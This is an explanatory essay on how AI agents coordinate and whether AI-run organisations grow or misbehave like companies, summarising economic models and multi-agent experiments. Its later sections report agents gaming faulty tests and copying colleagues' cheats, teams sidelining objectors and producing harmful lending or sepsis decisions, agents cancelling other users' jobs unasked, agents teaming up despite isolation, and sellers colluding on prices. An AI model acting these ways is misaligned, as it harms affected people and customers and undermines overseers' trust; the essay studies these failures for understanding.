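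Patel's hope of a firm without a principal-agent problem therefore looks doubtful. If each copy has goals that refer to itself, the copy that runs the phone division may hoard computing power needed elsewhere in the firm, as human managers hoard staff. If the copies care only about a shared goal, they won't fight over budgets, but a copy that audits another's work may have no reason to report a fraud that serves that goal. The A-corp proposal in *How to Count AIs* would avoid the need to count individual AIs by holding a whole AI-run company responsible, but the company's owners would still need an auditor they could trust. A model from a different developer would be a better auditor than another copy, though models from different developers make some of the same mistakes.

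## Would AI workers escape the coordination problems that limit companies?

Even an owner with an auditor she trusts still has to coordinate thousands of workers. Human companies get worse at this as they grow, which is a large part of why no single company employs everyone. If AI workers coordinated much better than people do, an AI organisation could grow larger than any company in history, and past companies would be a poorer guide to it.

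### Why companies stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist. A baker could buy everything she needs on the open market, including an hour of kneading each morning. But every day she would have to find the best price, agree terms, and make sure the kneader turned up. It is usually cheaper to employ somebody and tell him what to do. Under Coase's rule, as *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) puts it, firms expand when giving orders inside the company costs less than buying from outside, and contract when buying gets cheaper.

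The opposite puzzle is why one company doesn't do everything. Frank Knight, another economist, observed in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profits gives every firm a strong reason to keep growing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, credit Coase and Austin Robinson with an early answer, that coordination gets harder as a firm grows. Later economists worked out why.

Companies are hard to coordinate partly because people have limited attention. Two people who work side by side know what the other is doing, but twenty people form 190 pairs, which is more than anyone can follow. So the company splits them into teams and appoints managers. If each manager can keep track of seven people, six layers of managers can direct about 118,000 staff.

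Those layers then lose information. If each handoff keeps 90% of the important information, about half of what a clerk passes on survives the six handoffs between her and the chief executive. Her reports also leave out what she knows but can't easily explain.

The principal-agent problem also gets worse as a company grows. Managers look after their own careers, teams start to pursue their own targets, and one person's slacking is harder to spot among thousands of workers than among six.

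### What copies might avoid

Hadfield and Koh argue that these obstacles seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI". AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, whereas people have to talk. Most people would rather not work, but developers can in principle train an AI that never shirks, so nobody has to supervise it. *Organizing Intelligence* adds that copies of one model can hand over their complete working state, such as a whole codebase and every intermediate step, while a person could give only a summary. Patel's account of an automated firm also assumes that AI will have these advantages.

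The point about handoffs is the most convincing. When a claims clerk goes on holiday, her replacement gets a page of notes, whereas an AI copy that takes over from another can read everything the first one read and wrote. But copies have limited attention too. If a hundred of them each write 10,000 words an hour, no copy can absorb the resulting million words an hour and also do its own work, so something has to decide what each of them should read.

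Shared weights help AI workers coordinate less than one might expect, because workers mostly need to tell each other about recent changes, such as a customer changing her mind or a wing getting heavier. A copy that hasn't been told about a change won't know about it, just as a person wouldn't.

The hope that AI workers will share a goal is the weakest, since copies with the same weights can still pursue different goals. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that we cannot be sure what AI agents are optimising, and that agents might cheat in ways people can't detect. A firm that stopped supervising its AI workers because it believed their designers had removed the urge to shirk would be relying entirely on that belief being correct.

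Hadfield and Koh also give reasons firms might grow that don't depend on better teamwork. Like Patel, they think a firm could improve every copy of its AI with what its agents learn at work. Skills learned in one industry might transfer to others, so the firm could expand into those too. They cite a model in which the cost of running a varied business falls steadily and the economy switches quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones operating across many industries. They add that such firms wouldn't necessarily have market power or harm consumers.

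### A model of how big a firm should be

*Organizing Intelligence*, by Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, turns part of this argument into mathematics. Its simplest example uses this formula:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^y × 1/(1 + m)

Here m is the number of workers. L is their competence, or how good they are at the tasks themselves, and y is their average coordination capability, or how well they work together. The other parts of the formula work like this:

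- The term with e is the benefit of dividing up the work. It is 2.4 for one worker and 4.5 for six, and it never passes 5.75, because most of the gain from specialising comes early.
- (1 + m)^y is what each worker gains by building on what colleagues have done.
- 1/(1 + m) is the cost of splitting attention among more people.

The last two combine into (1 + m)^(y − 1), which shrinks as the firm grows if y is below 1. Output per worker rises at first because a small firm gains more from dividing the work than it loses to coordination, but later the gain runs out while the loss continues.

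To find the turning point, take the logarithm of the formula and ask what a slightly larger firm would change. Growth adds 1.75/(1 + m)² through finer division of work and subtracts (1 − y)/(1 + m) through worse coordination. These are equal when 1 + m = 1.75/(1 − y), so:

best size = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

| Coordination capability (y) | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size, if L = 1 |
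|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising |

Even the small move from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the best firm five times as large. Above 1, each worker gains more from extra colleagues than it loses to the extra coordination, so a bigger firm always produces more per worker. *Organizing Intelligence* calls AI of this kind "supercooperative". It would require something like copies that can all use a solution as soon as one finds it, without spending much time hearing about everything else.

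In a large market, the industry's structure changes sharply when AI's y passes 1. Until then, the industry meets extra demand by adding firms of limited size. Afterward, a single AI firm can undercut them all, and in the limit it takes almost the whole market. Smaller specialist markets can still support human firms, because a giant firm can't use its advantage with so few customers. If coordination keeps improving, the giant firm may even shrink, since it needs fewer copies to supply every buyer.

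### Why cleverer workers don't make a bigger firm

In the model, competence (L) multiplies output by the same factor in a firm of six and a firm of six hundred, so doubling it doubles output at every size and leaves the best size unchanged. If an insurer's clerks all became twice as good at assessing claims, the insurer would settle more claims, but its departments would misunderstand each other just as often. When *Organizing Intelligence* gives AI better task skills than any human in the example, but only average human coordination, the best size for an AI firm is still about seven copies.

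The example also shows how a varied human team can beat AI that is more capable than any of its members. Suppose the work needs coding and writing, and a firm's competence depends on its average skill at each:

L = 2/(1/coding + 1/writing)

This average, called the harmonic mean, penalises weakness in either task, because excellent code is of limited use if nobody can follow the instructions. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse, so each alone has a competence of only 1.8. But three coders and three writers together average 5 at both tasks, which gives the group a competence of 5.

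An AI that scores 4 at both tasks would have a competence of 4, more than twice that of any person here. If it coordinates as well as the people do, at 0.75, six copies would produce 11.0 each, while members of the mixed human team produce 13.8 each. Adding copies doesn't help, because every copy has the same weaknesses. *Organizing Intelligence* calls the human advantage "mosaic intelligence".

The human team's advantage depends on the model's assumption that the AI firm uses only one kind of AI. A real firm could buy one AI for coding and another for writing, or train specialised versions, as Patel expects. Once a single AI scores above 5 at both tasks, this human team loses its lead even against identical copies of that AI. So mosaic intelligence is a good reason why AI that beats most individuals might not immediately replace companies, but it isn't a lasting barrier.

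The coordinator in the example scores 1 at both tasks and 0.97 for coordination, so she would rank last on any test of individual ability. Alone she produces about 2.3, but when she joins six specialists, the firm's total output rises by more than eight, from about 82.7 to 91.0.

### How much depends on the assumptions

*Organizing Intelligence* presents these throughout as results of its assumptions, not forecasts. It calls the formula a little "ad hoc", and its general results rely on looser assumptions about how output changes with size. It also lists factors that would probably prevent a single giant firm in practice, including regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts.

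The model's specific numbers are not a reliable guide to the size of real companies. At a coordination capability of 0.75, the best firm size is six workers, yet Walmart employs about two million. For two million to be the best size, coordination capability would have to be about 0.999999, which nobody could measure in an individual. It would have to include everything that helps people work together, such as management, computers and company habits, and the model leaves out internal hierarchy.

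The best size can also matter little for output per worker. At y = 0.99 the best firm has 174 workers, but a firm with a million workers would produce only about 7% less per worker. Almost any other advantage of size, such as a discount on computer chips, would outweigh that. If y rises from 0.99 to 1.01, crossing the threshold at 1, the best size jumps from 174 to infinity, but output per worker in the million-worker firm rises by only about a third. That is still enough to take over a market in which customers buy only on price.

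The model is most useful for its distinction between competence and coordination. It explains how AI could get much better at tests without changing the size of firms, and how a modest improvement in teamwork could then change firm size a great deal. Whether AI will ever pass the threshold is an empirical question, as *Organizing Intelligence* says.

### Bigger companies or smaller ones?

Klein and Wieczorek also begin with Coase, but they expect AI to break up large firms in many industries by making it much cheaper to buy work from outside.

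Suppose a company uses 50 outside software services and every pair needs its own connection. The company must maintain 1,225 connections, and a 51st service would add 50 more. If all the services use one shared protocol, a standard way of exchanging requests, the company needs only 50 connections, and the 51st service adds one. The company could then hire a specialised AI agent for each small job instead of running a department. In what Klein and Wieczorek call a headless firm, a customer or employee would state a goal, a thin layer of shared standards would pass it on, and a market of competing agents would do the work.

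They add that knowledge goes out of date faster than it used to. A company that handles its own tax, law and software has to keep up with changes in all of them, whereas a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients.

Their argument depends on whether the company can check the work cheaply. They write the cost of checking one task as:

checking cost = b × k^γ + d × q × k²

k is the number of outside agents involved, and b and d set how much effort each kind of checking takes. The first part covers checks on one agent's work at a time. It grows slowly if γ is below 1, because the company can reuse tests. The second part covers checks that the agents' results fit together, and q measures how closely those results depend on each other.

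For example, if b and d are 1 and γ is 0.5, going from 4 agents to 16 raises the cost from 2 to 4 when the results don't depend on each other, but from 3.6 to 29.6 when q is only 0.1. An insurer could therefore safely buy translations and damage estimates from different agents, but would struggle to have 16 of them update the same accounts. Klein and Wieczorek accept this, and exclude bank ledgers and safety-critical systems from their prediction. They expect small firms to gain most where knowledge changes quickly, common standards are feasible and a company can easily switch its main databases.

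Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, and their evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. But they make testable predictions. If they are right, connecting another agent should cost about the same however many a company already uses, and the coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as the number of agents grows.

The two models are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. *Organizing Intelligence* focuses on coordination inside the firm, and *The Headless Firm* mostly on coordination between firms. Under Coase's rule, a firm's size depends on the difference between the costs of these two kinds of coordination, and AI will probably reduce both. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that AI could also automate monitoring and reporting inside a company, which on its own would favour larger firms.

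Which cost falls faster may depend on why AI agents coordinate well. If they do so because they share weights, the advantage extends across companies, since two businesses that rent the same model also share its weights. They could deal with each other almost as smoothly as two departments of one company and would have little reason to merge. If agents coordinate well because they share private records and a common goal, the advantage stays inside the firm and favours larger firms. The second reason seems more important to me for work that involves money or secrets, because copies that negotiate for different owners will still hide things from each other, however similar their training.

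Early evidence from business can't settle whether AI workers would escape these problems. *Organizing Intelligence* cites findings that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar start-ups and have flatter hierarchies. Klein and Wieczorek would expect that, but so would Imas, Koh and Legg, as long as AI is better at tasks than at teamwork.

### How well agents have worked together

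*Organizing Intelligence* summarises two 2025 studies in which teams of AI agents coordinated badly. Cemri and colleagues found that multi-agent systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information in handoffs or failed to check results properly. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. Without coordination, agents multiplied each other's errors up to 17-fold.

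Teams also look better than they are if they use more computing power than the single agent they compete with. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment that gave both sides the same amount. It compared one agent with five kinds of team, using four models from 2025 on problems that required several steps of reasoning. The single agent nearly always did at least as well, which the researchers attributed to teams losing information at each handoff. Teams did better when the researchers corrupted the text, because dividing it up helped to separate the useful parts from the noise. Working in teams also helped weaker models more than stronger ones.

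These results are now mainly of historical interest, since newer models coordinate better. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions and a shared forum, and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic sent independent agents to search assigned parts of the code. With its Mythos Preview model, the results were:

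| | Coordinating group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens (fragments of text) used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where they searched | Wherever they chose | The core directories Anthropic assigned |

In the first row, the group looks almost thirteen times as good, but the group used about four times as many tokens and found roughly half of its flaws outside the directories the independent agents searched. Counting only flaws in those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in flaws per token. A fairer test would let the independent agents search anywhere too. Without one, we can't tell how much of the group's advantage came from talking and how much came from its freedom to look where flaws were easy to find.

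The coordinating agents did divide up the work sensibly. They built their own tools, specialised in different kinds of flaw, and were still finding new flaws at a steady rate late in the run. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible should use both.

Searching for flaws is also easy to share, because one agent's oversight doesn't spoil another's work. In Anthropic's second, harder experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents were told to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours. Agents proposed changes to the shared code, which could then be merged or left out.

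As the groups of agents grew, they merged a smaller share of their proposals. The drop was steep for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 proposals, respectively, but closed few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of its changes.

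Keeping to your own files can work if someone else makes sure the parts fit together. Boeing's wing designers leave the turbine blades to others, but Boeing also employs people to check the fit. The agents' games were all poor. They didn't run at a playable speed, and their controls were incomprehensible. Giving agents set roles, or appointing one as chief executive, made little difference. A high merge rate shows that agents avoided getting in each other's way, which is only part of what a company needs from its staff.

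### When each member knows something different

A company's main advantage over one person is that its members know different things. To test whether AI groups can use that advantage, Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while decisive facts in favour of the better one were split among them. Each group discussed the choice and then voted.

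Groups using Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups that chose wrongly had the information they needed, and their members were capable of using it, but they failed to pool it. Human groups fail in the same way, since people tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

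This result is a serious problem for the claim that copies of a model can hand work to each other without losing information because they share weights. All four agents in a group were copies of the same model and could have listed every fact they had, but they either kept facts to themselves or gave in when the others seemed to agree.

Telling agents to listen more wouldn't be enough, because they also have to judge whether a lone warning is real or made up. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to rely on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. Newer models were better at spotting the liar from contradictions between reports, but older ones were easy to mislead. Human organisations have reputations, audits and courts to help them decide whom to trust, and Anthropic points out that agents don't yet have equivalents.

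Larger groups can find it even harder to agree on the truth. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag. Agents met in pairs, told each other which country they thought the flag belonged to, and revised their guesses. With copies of OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, average accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents, then fell. In one example with the French flag, a group of 4 had too little evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag also has red and white vertical bands.

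Large groups were less likely than small ones to unite behind a wrong answer. They more often split into two camps, because extra members added support for both the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Limited memory may have contributed, since each agent remembered at most eight messages, which could cover half of a group of 16 but only a sixteenth of a group of 128.

In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a summary from NTT Research, where both researchers work, Shaw warns that the number 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. It would be a mistake to design a company around that number. But the experiment shows that adding copies can reduce accuracy even when every copy is honest and has the same goal, so a shared goal alone doesn't remove the limits on size.

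Pavlova and Tanaka also found some support for mosaic intelligence. Teams of eight whose members could all see each other's answers did best when they mixed GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4. The two models were about equally accurate alone but made different mistakes. In another arrangement, a manager that saw no part of the flag decided from the others' reports. With the same observers, GPT-5.4 was right 57% of the time as manager and GPT-4o about 48%. So it mattered who coordinated, as in the *Organizing Intelligence* example. But here both the varied team and the useful manager were AI, which suggests that people may not keep either advantage for long.

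### Can AI learn to coordinate?

Developers have only recently started to train agents to work together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve goals together. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves unprompted into teams during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

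Large teams of agents may not deserve most of the credit for recent AI breakthroughs. *Organizing Intelligence* reports an estimate by Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier. He attributes the rest to single agents that have become better at long tasks. This is one person's estimate, and nobody can divide the credit for a proof very precisely, but Brown has little reason to play down his own field. OpenAI's researchers also say that agents in training easily fall into working separately instead of dividing up the job, so even 10,000 agents on one problem may work together less than one would expect.

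The available measurements also show strongly diminishing returns. *Organizing Intelligence* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that the output of AI teams grows roughly as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten times as many agents would then produce three to five times as much. That power corresponds to y in the model, so today's AI would be well short of the threshold and below the 0.75 that the example gives human specialists. The figure leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often why people use a large team. Naam similarly argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help a good deal with speed, but that their help with harder problems diminishes very quickly and may stop altogether.

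Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, has become more optimistic since he predicted that people would need to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published on One Useful Thing, he writes that he was wrong and that organising work is another thing AI can learn to do. Anthropic's results partly support him, since Mythos 5 was much better than the other models at pooling facts. But Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't automatically come with greater intelligence. In the game experiment, Mythos Preview mostly avoided shared files, while Sonnet 5 managed to work on them.

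I think Mollick is probably right about the direction, and that current AI teams are weak evidence about what later ones will do. A developer that learns how to train AI to coordinate can give that skill to every copy at once, as with any other skill. That makes AI more likely to eventually coordinate better than people, but it doesn't show that y will ever pass 1, because even a copy that coordinates very well has limited attention to divide.

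*Organizing Intelligence* proposes measuring this directly. Testers would add identical copies while keeping computing power per copy fixed, record how total output changes, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. Most benchmarks still test one agent at a time, so they could miss the improvement that matters most for the size of firms.

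## Do organisations of AI agents misbehave as companies do?

Testing one agent at a time can also miss how a group treats the people its work affects. Companies can do serious harm that their staff don't intend, as with the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry. One reason is that each person sees only a small part of the result. Sharing responsibility also makes people less likely to act. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people who overheard an emergency were slower to help if they thought others could hear it too. Narrow targets can also lead staff to commit fraud. Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion.

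Researchers have built small AI organisations to see whether they go wrong in the same ways as companies. Many do, though results vary a good deal between models and tasks.

### An AI consultancy and an AI software team

In the most direct test, by Shen and colleagues, AI organisations did better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at following standards of behaviour. The organisation and the single agent always used the same model, in most cases Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

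Ten of the 12 tasks were requests to a consultancy, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a bank wanted to make its consumer lending more profitable, and mentioned that its best customers were often poor households that kept refinancing and paying late fees. This task was based on the case against Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. Other clients wanted to sell more painkillers, shrink a workforce or influence voters.

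In the AI consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent had a list of the same roles and an instruction to imagine their discussion first, so any difference between the two is harder to attribute to role-play.

AI graders then scored each proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. They judged business value as a sceptical client would, asking whether the proposal tackled the client's actual problem, offered specific new ideas, and promised savings and quick results. For ethics, they used eight criteria, including discrimination, cruelty and privacy, adapted from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. A low ethics score therefore means that the proposal departed from the standard Anthropic had trained the model to meet.

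In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a software project among coding agents, who had to approve each other's work. One team built a program to recommend 50 news articles, using data in which false stories attracted more views. Another built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues could score these programs by running them, without AI graders.

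The single agent and the organisation differed sharply on the bank task. The single agent refused to target poor borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas and steering them towards refinancing, with paperwork to help the bank defend itself to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, while the organisation averaged 0.35 and 0.8.

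Across all ten consultancy tasks, the single agent led by 2.92 points on the 1 to 7 ethics scale. Refusing a request earned top marks for ethics, and the single agent refused more often, but it still led by 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. When it did what the client asked, it usually found a less harmful way to do it.

### How objections get lost

Some agents in the consultancy objected. The others ignored their emails, stopped writing to them, and kept exchanging ideas with whoever was still contributing. The communications director therefore heard mostly from agents that had no objection, and rarely refused the client. A company can sideline an awkward employee in much the same way. Its managers may do so to protect their careers, but the agents had no careers, and a preference for colleagues who helped with the task was enough to sideline the objectors.

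Some agents noticed a problem but tried to be helpful, so they added a caveat to a harmful proposal instead of opposing it. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, often didn't consider ethics at all.

The news task shows how far a team that divides its work can depart from its stated aim. In one run, an agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the stories most likely to be false first. Of the 50 articles the team's program recommended, 44 were false, compared with 10 for the single agent's program. The team's program also attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. Reviewers, who might have caught the contradiction, tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. Shen and colleagues found that simple forms of review did not close the gap between teams and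 single agents.

Across 90 versions of the consultancy, changing its size, hierarchy or lines of communication made little difference to how ethical its proposals were. The proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more, and adding even a few of them made proposals less ethical without a matching gain in business value.

The choice of model mattered much more. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the 0 to 1 scale fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 for the news task. Sonnet 4 had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mostly had no gap, because its single agents scored as badly as its organisations. Agents using GPT-5-mini often failed to send their emails in the right format.

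The experiment doesn't measure how often real AI organisations misbehave, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. Its use of AI graders is another weakness. To check the graders, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a 0 to 1 scale, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the graders gave them 0.85 and 0.42. People and graders therefore agreed that organisations did worse on average, but they often disagreed about individual proposals, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.566. Each proposal had only one human rater, who was not an expert in ethics.

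### When safety is everybody's job

The results for Opus 4.5 suggested that better models might solve the problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five Anthropic models, using the two software tasks and ten consultancy requests. Their software team had a project manager and eight coders, who couldn't message each other. This table gives the number of percentage points by which the team's program fell behind the single agent's:

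| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of recommended news that was true |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task, where the team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test than the single agent's did. It had the smallest gap on the news task, so testing it only on news would have given no warning of the sepsis result.

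The team had some reason for its choice. The task set a budget of $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients in every 100, so it would miss at least half of the 28 who had sepsis. The instructions also included a target of catching 95% of cases, which was impossible within the budget, and a warning that missing a case was fatal. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's compromise as the right one because that agent saw the whole problem. That seems reasonable here, but it is a judgement about priorities as well as a measurement.

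To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. When agents in teams did notice the harm, they were more likely than single agents to ignore it, explain it away or say that it was someone else's job. Across the five models, the single agent caught on average 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team did. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, only 4 points of that lead remained.

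This is good evidence, though not proof, that diffusion of responsibility caused much of the harm on the sepsis task, because the researchers observed these behaviours but didn't control them. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only about 16% of the gap, and teams rarely noticed any harm.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable:

- a group chat for the whole team, although this partly helped the two most capable models on the sepsis task
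- review of each coder's work, by a colleague or by the manager, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems
- telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system
- requiring coders to report any safety concern to the manager.

Two changes together worked best: making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. With both changes, teams did about as well as single agents on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below single agents on the news task. On the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough for the team to outperform the single agent.

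Most of this also happens in companies. Making everybody responsible for safety fails there, and a compliance officer who can only comment on other people's work has little effect if they ignore her. But a human engineer may keep quiet because she fears her boss, whereas the agents kept quiet largely because their developers had trained them to stick to their assignments. That training is usually desirable, since an agent that rewrites a colleague's work whenever it disagrees could do a lot of damage. Appointing a safety lead makes the wider problem part of one agent's assignment, so that agent can address it without overstepping its role.

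A smaller simulation points the same way. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a fictional service company with five AI managers handling an outage at an important customer. Each manager summarised the incident in terms of its own job, and the next built on that summary. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer mentioned the cause. The billing system also showed the customer's outage clock as stopped, although the customer should have been due a review and credit. All five managers had seen the decisive evidence in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. A single agent with the same information did not make this mistake. The simulation's designer had to try several scenarios before finding one in which the team went wrong, because the agents stayed honest when the temptation to lie was obvious. The simulation therefore shows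 that teams of agents can fail in this way, but not that such failures are common.

### How cheating spreads

In the tests so far, agents mostly did harm without noticing it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that broke a rule they could read. Its 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents and six leading commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

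Whether agents cheated depended heavily on what they had seen colleagues do. These figures come from several experiments, so they are only roughly comparable:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

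The reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats it saw, but a third of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated. In a company, a rejected expense claim may deter colleagues because they can imagine losing their jobs. But for an agent with no job to lose, a rejected cheat is mainly an example of how to get past the test.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Acceptance might act as permission, or the cheat might supply a method the agent lacked. Both seem to matter. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record showed that the system had accepted it, which supports the first explanation. But in another experiment, most agents also copied cheats labelled "rejected", which is hard to explain unless they were also learning the method.

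Some agents cheated without an example to copy, including 33% of those in teams that started with an empty record, who cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated. Much like a sales target at Wells Fargo, the sentence defines what counts as success but not what workers should refuse to do to achieve it.

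Cheating could also spread from a single agent. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure fell to 39%. Whoever runs a team of agents can therefore reduce cheating by replacing the agents' memories, which a company can't do with its staff.

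Early warnings from honest agents reduced cheating the most. When agents could see one cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so agents working in a group do not inevitably copy their colleagues. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and he notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. His agents also had no honest way to pass, whereas most workers under pressure can meet at least part of their target honestly.

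Agents may also form groups that nobody planned. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents teamed up even though they were supposed to be isolated, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Agents that work for different people

Employees of a company share an employer, but as more people use agents, many agents will have to share calendars, budgets and computers with agents that work for someone else. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the shared agent got better results for the group in every setting.

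In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent using Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't communicate. In another setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, a single Opus 5 agent succeeded for about 85% of patients and separate agents for 70%.

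Some of this failure came from inaction. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba instead overstepped, cancelling or shrinking another user's jobs without asking between about four and seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. However, the group usually got more valuable work done in runs where agents interfered with each other.

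These results are more like departments fighting over a budget, or companies overfishing the same sea, than like fraud. Each agent can serve its own user reasonably well while the group does badly. The remedies were also ordinary. For groups of four and eight users, a team lead told to put the most valuable jobs first did better than a single agent serving everyone. In the clinic, clearer booking rules raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all scenarios from about 71% to 95%, which was also higher than the single agent's rate. So giving each user a separate agent doesn't have to make the group worse off, as long as somebody sets priorities.

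Users can also lose something when their agents settle a dispute. In Anthropic's experiment, copies of Mythos 5 that fought over how to translate a program sometimes ended the conflict by holding a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. A lawyer would be expected to ask her client before settling a case this way.

### Agents that try to make money

Agents' ability to work well together becomes a problem when they are supposed to compete. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market where each bought the same product at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model of such a market, competition removes nearly all profit. If the wholesale price is $10 and a competitor charges $15, a seller can charge $14.99 and take every customer. The competitor then has the same reason to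 undercut the seller, and the price falls until it is close to $10.

The agents avoided a price war. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still colluded by matching each other's public prices to the penny. Companies have long fixed prices in both ways for the same reason, since a price war hurts every seller.

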